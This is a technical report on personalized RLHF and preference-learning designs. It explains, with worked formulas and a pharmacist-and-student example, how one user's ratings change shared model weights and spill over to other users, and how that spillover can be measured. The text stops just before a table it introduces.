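# How one user's feedback changes the shared weights of a personalized language model

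## How models learn from users' preferences, and what users share

Personalized preference training uses feedback from individual users to adapt a language model to each of them, while most of the model stays shared. For example, a hospital pharmacist and a first-year nursing student might use the same assistant. The pharmacist wants two-line answers without pleasantries and rates nearly every answer, while the student wants the reasoning spelled out with an example and rates an answer only now and then. The company trains the model on both sets of ratings. The student's answers may then get shorter, depending on which weights the pharmacist's ratings change and whether the model also uses those weights to answer the student.

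The company can learn something about a person's preferences from a rating, an upvote or downvote, or a choice between two answers. From here on, "report" means any of these.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one step in a longer training sequence that also includes imitating example answers and, for tasks such as mathematics, rewards that a program can verify. Lambert writes that preference training mostly shapes style and other subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, which are the qualities the pharmacist and the student disagree about.

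RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions, and proceeds in two stages. The first fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. The data are usually comparisons: somebody saw answers A and B to the same prompt and preferred A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

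Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the gap in favour of the answer the person chose, and the push is stronger when the choice contradicts the current scores. Its size is one minus the probability that the model had given to that choice, which in the example is 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if the person picks B.

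The second stage trains the language model to write answers that score well. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it too hard ends up with answers that score high and read badly, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, write the objective as the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution over answers lies from the old one's. The ideal solution has a simple form:

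new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

With a large β the model stays close to where it started. With a small β the scores take over.

Some methods skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best known of them, DPO, which rearranges the last formula to express the scores in terms of the ideal model. It then replaces r in Bradley-Terry with β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old probability, so the language model can train directly on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. *KTO* (2024) doesn't require pairs either. It trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable, which is close to the feedback from a thumbs-up button in a chat window. In DPO and KTO, a report changes the language model's weights directly, rather than through a reward model as in RLHF.

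### Why one reward model serves disagreeing users badly

Preference training usually pools all the comparisons. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) still described most RLHF pipelines as learning a single reward model from everyone's annotations.

Suppose the pharmacist and the student repeatedly compare the same two answers, one short and one long. The pharmacist chooses the short answer 90 times, and the student chooses the long one 10 times. Li and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model, if it is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, gives each answer exactly its share of the recorded choices, which is 0.9 for the short one. They describe this as majority voting, but their formula counts comparisons rather than people, so the pharmacist's preference gets nine times the weight of the student's because she recorded nine times as many choices.

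The second stage can widen this lead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If the starting model writes only these two answers, and writes them equally often, the trained model gives the short answer 90% of the time with β = 1 and nearly 99% with β = 0.5. If both users had rated equally often, the gap would have been zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses such a case, in which one user prefers formal answers and the other casual ones, to show that a pooled reward can satisfy neither.

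Real datasets are far larger than this. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model, and that Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. Ninety ratings are a tiny share of a million, but they may be a much larger share of the pairs about drug interactions if few other users ask about those. A real network also applies what it learns from one prompt to similar prompts.

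Collecting more data does not remove disagreement between users. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that cannot tell users apart can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

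In a second result, Li and colleagues show that the error is larger for the smaller group of users. If 80% of users prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.76. That is 0.14 too low for the majority and 0.56 too high for the minority. If the majority grows to 90% of users, the pooled probability rises to 0.83 and the minority's error to 0.63.

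How much personalization matters depends on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. In one dataset, existing reward models simulated eight users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled reward model failed to capture that user's preferences. In another, five human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and each agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. Almost every method did about equally well on that dataset, and personalization added little.

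### Why a separate model for each user lacks data

One could go to the other extreme and train a separate reward model for each user, with nothing shared. The pharmacist's clicks could then never affect the answers the student gets. But he has rated ten answers, and a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They used largely simulated preferences to test one pooled reward model, one model per user, and a set of scoring functions that all users share but each user combines in a personal mix. The separate models did poorly. The shared functions with personal mixes reached the same performance with about 25 times less data from the user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) found a similar weakness in personal parameters that start from scratch. With only a few examples per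 user they overfit, meaning they memorize the examples and predict new choices badly.

Separate models for each user came second among the eight methods that Dong and colleagues compared, but their datasets hold between 53,000 and 333,000 samples for only five to eight users, real or simulated. Hardly anyone will rate thousands of answers to get a better assistant. Even with that much data, a method that learned from all users together beat the separate models by up to 6%.

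### Sharing most of the parameters

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between pooling users' feedback and training a separate model for each user as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Pooling causes bias because the model fits an average person who may not exist, while separate models have high variance because each learns from too few examples. Designers balance the two by combining a shared part that learns from everyone with a small personal part for each user.

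This report uses their notation throughout. Users are numbered 1 to N, and i and j stand for any two of them. The shared parameters ω are the weights used to produce or score answers for every user. The personal parameters θ_i are the weights or vectors used only for user i. User i's score for an answer y to a prompt x is r(x, y; ω, θ_i). In the simplest designs, the model uses ω to compute a list of features of the answer, and θ_i represents how much user i cares about each feature.

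The shared part of the model is much larger than the personal part. Barreto and colleagues built their reward model on Gemma 1.1 2B, a Google model with roughly two billion weights, and in one version each user's personal part was a list of 32 numbers. They want this imbalance because a short list needs few examples. With ten comparisons from a new simulated user, the model predicted that user's choices correctly around 70% of the time, and thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Nearly everything the model has learned about answers is in ω, which is trained on other people's reports.

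Barreto and colleagues also separate two phases. In what they call adaptation, ω stays fixed and a new user's reports fit only that user's own θ_i, so other users' scores don't change. In training, reports from many users fit ω and the personal parameters together, so one person's reports can change the features on which everyone's scores depend. A system that freezes ω for good prevents this, but it also stops learning anything from its users that it could apply to new ones.

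Their analysis also gives a bound on the error for the wider population. With a fixed number of raters, this bound never falls to zero, however many examples each rater supplies. For a fixed number of comparisons, it is lowest when a rater is drawn anew for each comparison. The pharmacist's ninetieth rating therefore adds little information about other people, but a plain average over comparisons gives it the same weight as the student's first.

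A new user receives the shared model without any θ_i. In Li and colleagues' design, for instance, a user with no history gets answers through a generic vector that represents the preferences users have in common. A change in ω can therefore affect people who have never rated anything.

### One round of federated learning

The path from one user to all the others is easiest to follow in federated learning, where each user's contribution arrives at a central server as a separate item. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google as a way to train on what people type and photograph without collecting the raw data. The participating devices are the clients. One round of their algorithm, Federated Averaging, goes as follows when it trains the shared parameters:

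1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current ω.
2. Each client trains that copy on its own data for a few passes. In a personalized system it can also update its θ_i, which never leaves the device.
3. Each client sends its new version of ω back, without the data.
4. The server averages the versions, and the next round starts from the average.

A client with n_k of the n training examples counts for n_k/n of the average. If the only clients were the pharmacist, with 90 reports, and the student, with 10, her version would count for 0.9 and his for 0.1. If a single weight in ω starts the round at 0, and her training moves it to +1 while his moves it to −1, the server sets it to 0.8. The server sends that value back to both of them, so the student starts the next round from a model that is much closer to the pharmacist's version than to his own.

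McMahan and colleagues expected such imbalance, since some people use an app far more than others, and designed the algorithm to learn well despite it. They did not address clients that send corrupted updates. A company that keeps all the reports in its own data centre gives the heavy rater the same influence, though less visibly. This is because, if every client in federated learning takes part and makes one gradient step on all its data, the weighted average equals one step on the pooled data.

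According to *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), most recent work that combines federated learning with RLHF still aims at one global model for everybody. With personal parameters, the outcome is harder to predict. The student's θ_j may correct for a shift in ω, or the student may have given too few reports for it to do so. The pharmacist has only said what she likes, but other users may exaggerate on purpose. Park and colleagues give the example of online rating systems, where people can give extreme ratings to pull the overall score towards their own view. Honest and exaggerated reports enter ω by the same route, which leaves the question of what changes for user j when user i rates an answer.

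## Three personalized designs and where one user's report lands in each

When user i rates an answer, the effect on user j depends on where the design keeps its personal parameters. Some designs compute shared features of an answer and learn separate weights on them for each user. Others feed a vector representing the user into one shared network, and still others sort users into groups and train a model for each group. Nearly all of them learn from comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, so differentiating that formula for a single report shows which weights the report changes. Spillover is the change that one user's reports cause, through the shared parameters, in what other users receive.

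### Shared features with personal reward heads

Park and colleagues compute a score in two steps. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of d numbers, φ(x, y). A trainable network with the weights ω then compresses that list into k features, ψ_ω(x, y), where k is much smaller than d. User i's weights on these features, θ_i, form a reward head, and the score is the weighted sum of the features:

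r(x, y; ω, θ_i) = ⟨ψ_ω(x, y), θ_i⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If one feature measures brevity and another measures the number of worked examples, the pharmacist's head might be (2, 0) and the student's (−1, 2).

Their Algorithm 1 learns ω and all the heads together:

1. It takes the comparisons of N users, with a label that shows who made each one.
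2. It searches for the ω and the heads θ_1 to θ_N that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. No head may exceed a fixed length B.
3. It collects every reward function whose score gaps on the recorded comparisons stay close to those of the best fit.
4. For each user, it picks the policy (a version of the language model that writes the answers) with the largest gain over a reference policy under the least favourable reward function in that collection.

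Step 2 maximizes the sum of log σ(r(x, y⁺; ω, θ_i) − r(x, y⁻; ω, θ_i)) over all users and all their comparisons, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Steps 3 and 4 keep the policy away from answers whose scores the data barely constrain. Park and colleagues left both steps out of their experiments.

The joint fit needs fewer comparisons because it has fewer numbers to learn. If ψ_ω is a plain linear map, the joint model learns dk + Nk numbers, while separate models that weigh the raw list learn Nd. With N = 1,000 users, a list of d = 4,096 numbers and k = 8 features, the joint model learns 40,768 numbers and the separate models learn about 4.1 million. Park and colleagues also bound how far each user's policy falls short of the best one. The error from learning the features shrinks as the total number of comparisons across all users grows. The error from learning the head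 is roughly √(k/n), where n counts only that user's comparisons, and they prove that no method can beat this order in the worst case. The student's eight weights therefore have to be learned from his own reports, even though other people's reports can help learn the features.

This gain requires users who differ. The diversity assumption is that the true heads spread roughly evenly over all k directions; formally, the squared k-th singular value of the matrix of heads is at least of order N/k. If all users had the same head, their comparisons would reveal only one weighted sum of the features, and the individual features would be poorly learned for a new user with other tastes. Without the assumption, Park and colleagues can still prove that the error falls as each user supplies more comparisons, but not that it falls as more users join.

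### What one comparison changes

Suppose user i prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. Write Δψ for the difference between the two answers' features and p for the probability that the model had given to this choice, so that p = σ(⟨Δψ, θ_i⟩). Training raises log p, and the chain rule gives the push on each part:

push on θ_i = (1 − p) · Δψ

push on ω = (1 − p) · Jᵀθ_i

Here J is the table of derivatives ∂Δψ/∂ω, which records how much each feature difference would change if a given shared weight changed. The factor 1 − p is the surprise of the report, which also sets the size of the push in an ordinary reward model. Personalization adds the factor θ_i, so a report moves the shared weights in proportion to the reporter's head. At the same level of surprise, doubling the head's length doubles the push. If a user's head is still all zeros, his first report doesn't move ω and only starts to fill in the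 head.

The effect on another user is easiest to see when the features are linear, ψ_ω = ωφ, with ω a table of k rows and d columns. A training step of size η then changes ω by η(1 − p) · θ_i Δφᵀ, where Δφ is the difference between the two answers' raw lists. Now take two other answers, whose raw lists differ by Δφ′. User j's score gap between them changes by

η (1 − p) · ⟨θ_i, θ_j⟩ · ⟨Δφ, Δφ′⟩

so the change depends on how surprising the report was, how alike the two users' heads are and how alike the two comparisons are.

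Suppose the pharmacist's head is (2, 0) and the student's is (−1, 2). The pharmacist prefers the shorter of two answers, a choice to which the model had given a probability of 0.73. With η = 0.1 and a Δφ of length 1, the short answer's lead in her scores grows by 0.1 × 0.27 × 4 = 0.108 through ω alone. The inner product of her head and the student's is −2, so her preference reduces the short answer's lead in his scores by 0.054. For a surgeon with the head (1, 0), the lead would grow by 0.054, and for a user with the head (0, 1), it would not change.

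In a pooled reward model everyone has the same head, so a report on these two answers moves everyone's scores in the same direction. Personal heads can reverse that direction, but only if they are accurate. The student has rated only ten answers, so his fitted head may still be close to the average user's, say (1, 0.5). Its inner product with the pharmacist's head is 2, so the report raises the short answer's score for him by 0.054, which is the opposite of what he wants.

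A user with a rare taste may be the only one whose head gives weight to a certain feature. Then only that user's reports change the feature's row of ω, so that user alone determines what the feature measures. The theory's diversity assumption excludes this case, but real users may not satisfy it.

In a deep network the features also share hidden layers, so a report about brevity can shift the feature for worked examples. The formula has the same form, but a k-by-k table of couplings between features replaces the single number ⟨Δφ, Δφ′⟩.

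Park and colleagues found that they needed to train a shared network. They took the five annotators with the most comparisons in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and used 5,373 training comparisons from each. In one version, they froze the first 70% of the language model's layers and trained the rest. With Meta's Llama-3 8B, personal heads on these trained features predicted choices significantly better than a pooled reward model. Personal heads did worse when the whole language model stayed frozen and only a final layer was trained. Because the annotators shared the layers that personalization needed, each one's reports could affect predictions for the other four.

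### How later designs divide the weights

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) builds on LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues. LoRe freezes the language model and learns a few shared score directions on top of it. Each user has a weight on every direction, and a user's weights must be zero or positive and add up to one. The inner product of two users' weights therefore lies between 0 and 1, so one user's report either moves another user's scores for the same two answers toward the reporter's preference or leaves them unchanged. With a single direction, every user's weight is 1 and LoRe becomes an ordinary pooled model.

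Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), allows negative weights, so one user can reward what another penalizes. On synthetic users with planted tastes, RBD with one direction predicted 89% of choices, while LoRe with one direction predicted 51%, which is chance. LoRe also reached 89% with two directions, but the two methods still differ in how one user's report affects another user. LoRe can place two users with opposite tastes on separate directions, so a report from one doesn't change the other's direction. RBD with one direction gives them weights of opposite sign on the same direction, so a report from one always shifts the other's scores the opposite way.

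RBD also splits each user's weights into a shared population term w̄ and a personal deviation δ_i. A report updates both, along with the shared directions. The update to w̄ changes every user's scores by the same amount, whatever their tastes, including those of newcomers, who start with w̄ alone. Because the loss averages over comparisons, people who rate more have more influence on w̄, as in a pooled model.

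In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) place the personal part inside the reward model rather than on top of it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix and adds a correction equal to the product of two thin matrices. For user i the correction is BW_i, where B is shared by all users and W_i is personal. One report moves B by (1 − p) · GW_iᵀ, where G holds the derivatives of the score gap with respect to the full weight matrix. W_i plays the same role as the head θ_i in Park and colleagues' design, and a user with a large W_i moves B further.

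This design doesn't assume that one set of common features fits everybody. If no common B can represent all the users' corrections, the guarantee includes an extra error term that more data won't remove. The personal part is also larger, with a thin matrix for each user instead of k numbers. On TL;DR, the method correctly predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

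PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, learns scoring functions that all users share and a personal mix of them for each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a test of PReF on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, with very diverse preferences. PReF predicted 94.4% of the choices of users who had taken part in training, but only 81.1% for new users. A single shared reward model with no personalization predicted about 90% for both groups, so PReF was more accurate for the users whose reports had trained its shared network and less accurate for new users.

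The same work proposes variational reward factorization (VRF), which infers a user's weights from that user's past comparisons:

1. An encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian distribution, with a centre for the taste it suggests and a spread for how uncertain that is.
2. The system multiplies these Gaussians into one for the user, so that more certain observations count for more.
3. It measures how far this Gaussian lies from each of K shared ones, the preference bases, and gives nearer bases more weight.
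4. The weights combine K shared scoring functions into the user's score.

Training updates all of Qwen3-0.6B, the language model behind the scoring functions, on everyone's comparisons, and the encoder takes its inputs from the same model. User i's report can therefore change how the system scores answers, where the bases lie, and even which weights it infers for user j from j's old reports. After training, the system stores the weights for users who took part, so those users' weights don't change until it trains again.

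VRF also reduces a report's effect on the shared network when the user has mixed tastes, with weights spread over several bases, rather than one clear style. It divides the score gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the gap across the user's bases. With a gap of 1 and no variance, the push is 0.27. With a variance of 4, the model's prediction becomes less certain and the surprise rises to 0.35, but the division by 1.6 reduces the push through the average gap to 0.22.

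### User embeddings

Li and colleagues' system, P-RLHF, has no reward heads. A small user model produces a user embedding, a vector e_i that stands for the user, and the language model receives it together with the prompt. The user model and the language model train together on a personalized version of DPO. If π(y | x, e_i) is the probability of answer y to prompt x for this user, one comparison gives

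push on ω = β (1 − p) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x, e_i) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x, e_i)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to ω. As in ordinary DPO, the report acts directly on the language model. No personal head multiplies the push, so the separation between users depends on what the network has learned to do with their embeddings. The effect on user j is proportional to the inner product of two such gradients, one computed with e_i and the other with e_j. If the embeddings are close, the gradients on the same prompt nearly coincide, and the report moves j's answers almost as much as i's. If the embeddings are far apart, the gradients may differ, but nothing in the architecture forces them to.

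Every report also trains the generic embedding used for people with no history. Li and colleagues' loss counts each report twice, once with the reporter's own embedding and once with the generic one, and a fixed setting divides the weight between the two. If the model already predicts the pharmacist's choices very well from her own embedding, another vote for a short answer causes almost no update through that term. The model may still predict the same choice poorly from the generic embedding, in which case the update through the other term stays large. The pharmacist can therefore keep influencing the responses new users get long after the model has learned her own preferences.

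Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers the vector instead of storing it. A shared encoder takes a user's comparisons and returns a distribution over a hidden vector z. Liu and colleagues describe both the reward model and the policy as depending on z. Training rewards correct predictions and penalizes distributions far from a prior, which is the distribution the model uses when it has no comparisons from a user.

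In VPL, shared weights produce the personal vector z. A report that changes the encoder can therefore change z for everyone whose comparisons pass through it, even people who have given no new reports. When each user supplies few comparisons, the encoder may also return nearly the same distribution for everyone, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* attributes this failure to the way VPL infers each user in isolation. After such a collapse, the system is effectively a pooled model, and user i's report changes the model for user j as much as for user i.

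### Clusters and mixtures

Training a separate language model for each person may be impractical, and Park and colleagues therefore also propose one for each cluster of users. Their Algorithm 3 takes the features that Algorithm 1 has learned and fits K heads, where K can be much smaller than the number of users. Each user belongs to the cluster whose head makes that user's own comparisons most probable. The training objective is

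Σ_i max_k Σ_c log P(choice c of user i under head k)

Because of the maximum, user i's report applies a push of (1 − p) · Δψ to the best-fitting head only. Everyone in the cluster shares this head, so the push reaches them in full, whatever their own preferences. The report leaves the heads of other clusters unchanged at this step, but it may already have affected their members when Algorithm 1 trained the features.

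A report can also move a user across a cluster boundary. Say the pharmacist's comparisons so far have a total log probability of −40.0 under cluster A's head and −40.2 under cluster B's, so she belongs to A. She then makes a choice that A gives a probability of 0.3 and B gives 0.7. The totals become −41.2 and −40.6, and she moves to B. Her earlier comparisons move with her, so cluster A loses about ninety reports in favour of short answers and cluster B gains them. This may shift both heads enough to make other users switch as well. With heads or embeddings, a small change in one report has a small immediate effect, but near a cluster boundary it can have a large one.

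Choosing the number of clusters involves the same bias-variance tradeoff as choosing between pooled and separate models. Having more clusters also changes the spillover, since each report then affects fewer people but makes up a larger share of their model's training data.

Their practical version, ClusterDPO, trains K whole language models. It starts by drawing K users at random and training one model on each user's comparisons. In every later round, it draws K users, matches each with the model that best fits that person's comparisons, and trains the matched models a little further. The models share only their starting point, so a report has no direct effect outside its own cluster. However, each cluster begins as one person's model, so users drawn first may influence where the clusters form more than those drawn later.

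PAL, a method by Chen and colleagues, represents each user as a mixture of K shared prototypes instead of assigning the user to one cluster. Answers and prototypes lie in the same space, and a user's ideal point is a weighted mix of the prototypes. Answers closer to that point score higher. If the score is minus the squared distance, a report from user i pushes prototype k by 2(1 − p) · w_ik · Δf, where w_ik is the user's weight on that prototype and Δf is the position of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. User j's ideal point then moves in proportion to ⟨w_i, w_j⟩. Two users who rely on the same single prototype therefore affect each other like members of one cluster. If they have no prototype in common, they affect each other only through the network that places the answers.

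MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group of users but only one policy for everybody. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give its objective as

maximize over π: the minimum over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · (divergence from the starting model)

Each group has its own reward model, but all groups share one policy, which is trained to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. While one group is clearly last, only its reward model affects how training changes the policy, so its members' reports shape the answers all users receive. Reports from a better-off group have no effect on the policy unless they change which group comes last.

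Small groups do badly under this method because their reward models have little data. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment on film reviews in which a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. The researchers' remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, uses the same division as LoRe, but with weights for each group instead of each user. It has a frozen language model, a shared linear layer on top, and group weights that are zero or positive and add up to one. The whole population's comparisons now train the shared layer, and the win rate rose by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. But a majority user's report can now change the minority's reward model and, through it, the common policy, even while the minority determines that policy.

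### How much the personal part adds

If personal parameters do little to predict a user's choices, most of what the model has learned from reports is in the shared part. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* compares several of these designs with a plain shared reward model. The figures below give the percentage of held-out choices each predicts correctly, averaged over training users and new users. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on value-laden prompts.

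| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shared model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VPL does worse than the plain model on all three datasets. LoRe and PAL do worse on the simulated users and about as well or slightly better on the human data. VRF gains almost five points on the simulated users but only about two on the human data. Because the comparison is between whole models, part of VRF's lead may come from better shared scoring functions rather than from the personal weights.

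Eldagla and colleagues separated these two sources by training RBD, then setting every personal deviation δ_i to zero and testing the model again. On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, they used data from 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model predicted choices about three percentage points better than the reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, which is within the noise. The result was the same when they tested only people with at least 250 comparisons. They found no reliable benefit from the deviations on PRISM either.

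The method can find individual tastes when the data contains them. On synthetic users, the direction fitted to a person predicted that person's choices 40 percentage points better than a direction fitted to someone else. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that they could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the frozen language model represents differently. VRF trains its whole language model, which may account for some of its gain on PRISM.

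In one test, personal weights did not improve accuracy for new users like the student. Eldagla and colleagues fitted deviations for 60 people who had not taken part in training. With five comparisons each, the personal fit was 1.2 points less accurate than the population term alone, which came entirely from other people's reports. With more comparisons, the difference disappeared.

LoRe's published accuracies are weak evidence to the contrary. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They report that the LoRe team, in correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to this bug.

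### Routes from one report to other users

| Design | Shared part | Personal part | Route of spillover | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward heads (Park and colleagues, LoRe, PReF) | Feature network or score directions | Head or mix of scores | The report changes the features in proportion to the reporter's head | Mainly users with overlapping heads; users with opposed heads can move the opposite way |
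| Shared low-rank adaptation (Liu and colleagues) | Matrix B | Matrix W_i | The report changes B in proportion to W_i | Users whose corrections use the same columns of B |
| Population term with deviations (Eldagla and colleagues) | Score directions and w̄ | Deviation δ_i | The report changes w̄ and the directions | Everyone, including new users |
| Stored user embedding (P-RLHF) | Language model and generic embedding | Embedding e_i | The report changes the weights that write answers, and the generic embedding | Users with similar embeddings most; new users through the generic embedding |
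| Inferred user vector (VPL, VRF) | Encoder and reward network; in VRF also the bases | Vector or weights inferred from past reports | The report changes the scores and the way the system infers users | Potentially everyone, even people with no new reports |
| Clusters (Park and colleagues) | One head or language model per cluster | Cluster membership | The report changes its cluster's model and can move its author to another cluster | Members of the same cluster; after a switch, members of both |
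| Prototypes (PAL) | Prototypes and the network that places answers | Mixing weights | The report moves each prototype in proportion to the reporter's weight on it | Users who rely on the same prototypes |
| One policy for all groups (MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF) | Policy; in SharedRep-RLHF also a feature layer | None for individuals; one reward model or set of weights per group | The report changes the worst-off group's reward, which steers the policy | Everyone |

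## What counts as spillover and how to measure it

A single training step shows how the pharmacist's report affects the student's answers, but not how much of that effect remains when training ends. Other users' reports push the same weights back, and the student's own head adjusts to the changed features. The remaining effect can be measured by training the model with and without the pharmacist's reports and comparing the student's answers.

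Let D be everyone's reports and D₋ᵢ the same data without user i's. In the model trained on D, the lead of answer y over answer y′ in user j's scores is

gap_j(D) = r(x, y; ω(D), θ_j(D)) − r(x, y′; ω(D), θ_j(D))

and the spillover from user i to user j on these two answers is

S(i→j) = gap_j(D) − gap_j(D₋ᵢ)

Both runs refit θ_j, because the student would never use an old head with new features. For someone with no history, the comparison uses the system's default for new users, such as the generic embedding in P-RLHF.

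One can also keep user i in both runs and change only what she reports. This version shows what a user could achieve by exaggerating. Poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant false reports, also use it. The two versions can give very different results. If the pharmacist's honest reports repeat what everyone else has said, leaving them out changes almost nothing, but replacing them with exaggerated ones may change a lot.

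Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the training data, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. A difference between the runs with and without user i is evidence of spillover only if it is larger than the differences between runs on identical data.

### Weights, scores and answers

The simplest comparison is the distance between the two sets of shared weights, but this distance can be large even when no user's scores have changed. Suppose the features are brevity and worked examples, in that order, and the heads are (2, 0) for the pharmacist and (−1, 2) for the student. A second run might learn the same features in the opposite order, with the heads (0, 2) and (2, −1). Many shared weights would differ, but every score would be the same.

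More generally, if a matrix R rotates the features and all the heads together, the scores don't change, because ⟨Rψ, Rθ_i⟩ = ⟨ψ, θ_i⟩. Park and colleagues' theory allows for this, since under their assumptions the learned features come close to the true ones only up to an orthonormal transformation, meaning a rotation or a reflection.

Scores don't have this problem if we compare the gaps between answers to the same prompt. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the user's choice probabilities nor the trained policy. Such a shift is therefore not spillover, even though it changes every score.

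Kang's analysis also includes a matrix G, the average of θ_jθ_jᵀ across users, that can summarize the effect on a whole population. If an answer's features change by g while the heads stay fixed, user j's score changes by ⟨θ_j, g⟩, and the average squared change across users is gᵀGg. Kang uses this quantity to determine whether users' choices can reveal an error in the shared features. It can also be used to measure spillover, because it distinguishes changes that matter to many users from changes in features that no head uses.

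The same change in scores can have very different effects on the answers the student reads. Suppose the starting model writes a short and a long answer equally often, and spillover raises the short answer's lead in score by 0.108. If the lead was zero and β = 1, the trained model's probability of writing the short answer rises from 50% to 53%. If the lead was zero and β = 0.1, it rises from 50% to 75%. If the lead was already 5 and β = 1, it rises only from 99.3% to 99.4%.

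Kang assumes that each user's best answer outscores the next one by at least a fixed margin. If the system always gives the top-scoring answer, the user gets the same answer as before as long as no score moves by more than half of that margin. A slightly larger change can replace the answer completely. A study that measures only scores can therefore overstate or understate what other users notice.

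### Leakage, transfer and the cost of pooling

Spillover differs from privacy leakage, in which someone learns about a user's data from the trained model. If the pharmacist rated an answer about an unusual drug combination, an attacker might later recover that fact from the model even if the student's everyday answers never changed. Conversely, her ratings might make everyone's answers shorter without revealing anything about her. User-level differential privacy limits both, because it guarantees that changing all of one user's data barely changes the probability of any training outcome.

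Spillover can also be useful. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues' shared feature layer lets comparisons from the whole population help a small group. S(i→j) counts help and harm alike. To tell them apart, we can test the models trained with and without the pharmacist's reports on choices by the student that neither model was trained on. If the model trained with her reports predicts those choices better, the reports have helped him.

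Pooling feedback from many honest users can do harm that no single user causes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* says that averaging conflicting preferences creates a systematic bias toward the majority. In the earlier example of an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the pooled probability was 0.56 too high for the minority. If 1,000 users had rated equally often, removing one member of the majority would lower the pooled probability by only 0.00014. A strict limit on each user's influence would leave this error almost unchanged, because the error comes from the model's design and the size of the groups.

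### One shared direction and ten users

In a plain average of N equally active users, each contributes 1/N. A small constructed example shows why shared features don't follow this rule. An answer has two features, brevity and worked examples, and each user reports a taste vector v_i with a weight for each. The system has one shared direction b, of length 1, and one personal number a_i per user, so it represents user i's taste as a_i b. Training minimizes the squared error

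Σ_i |v_i − a_i b|²

For any given b, the best personal number is a_i = ⟨v_i, b⟩. The best b is then the direction that maximizes Σ⟨v_i, b⟩², which is the top eigenvector of the matrix Σ v_i v_iᵀ.

Nine users care only about brevity and report (1, 0). If they are the only users, b is also (1, 0), and the model represents their taste perfectly. The table shows what happens when a tenth user joins.

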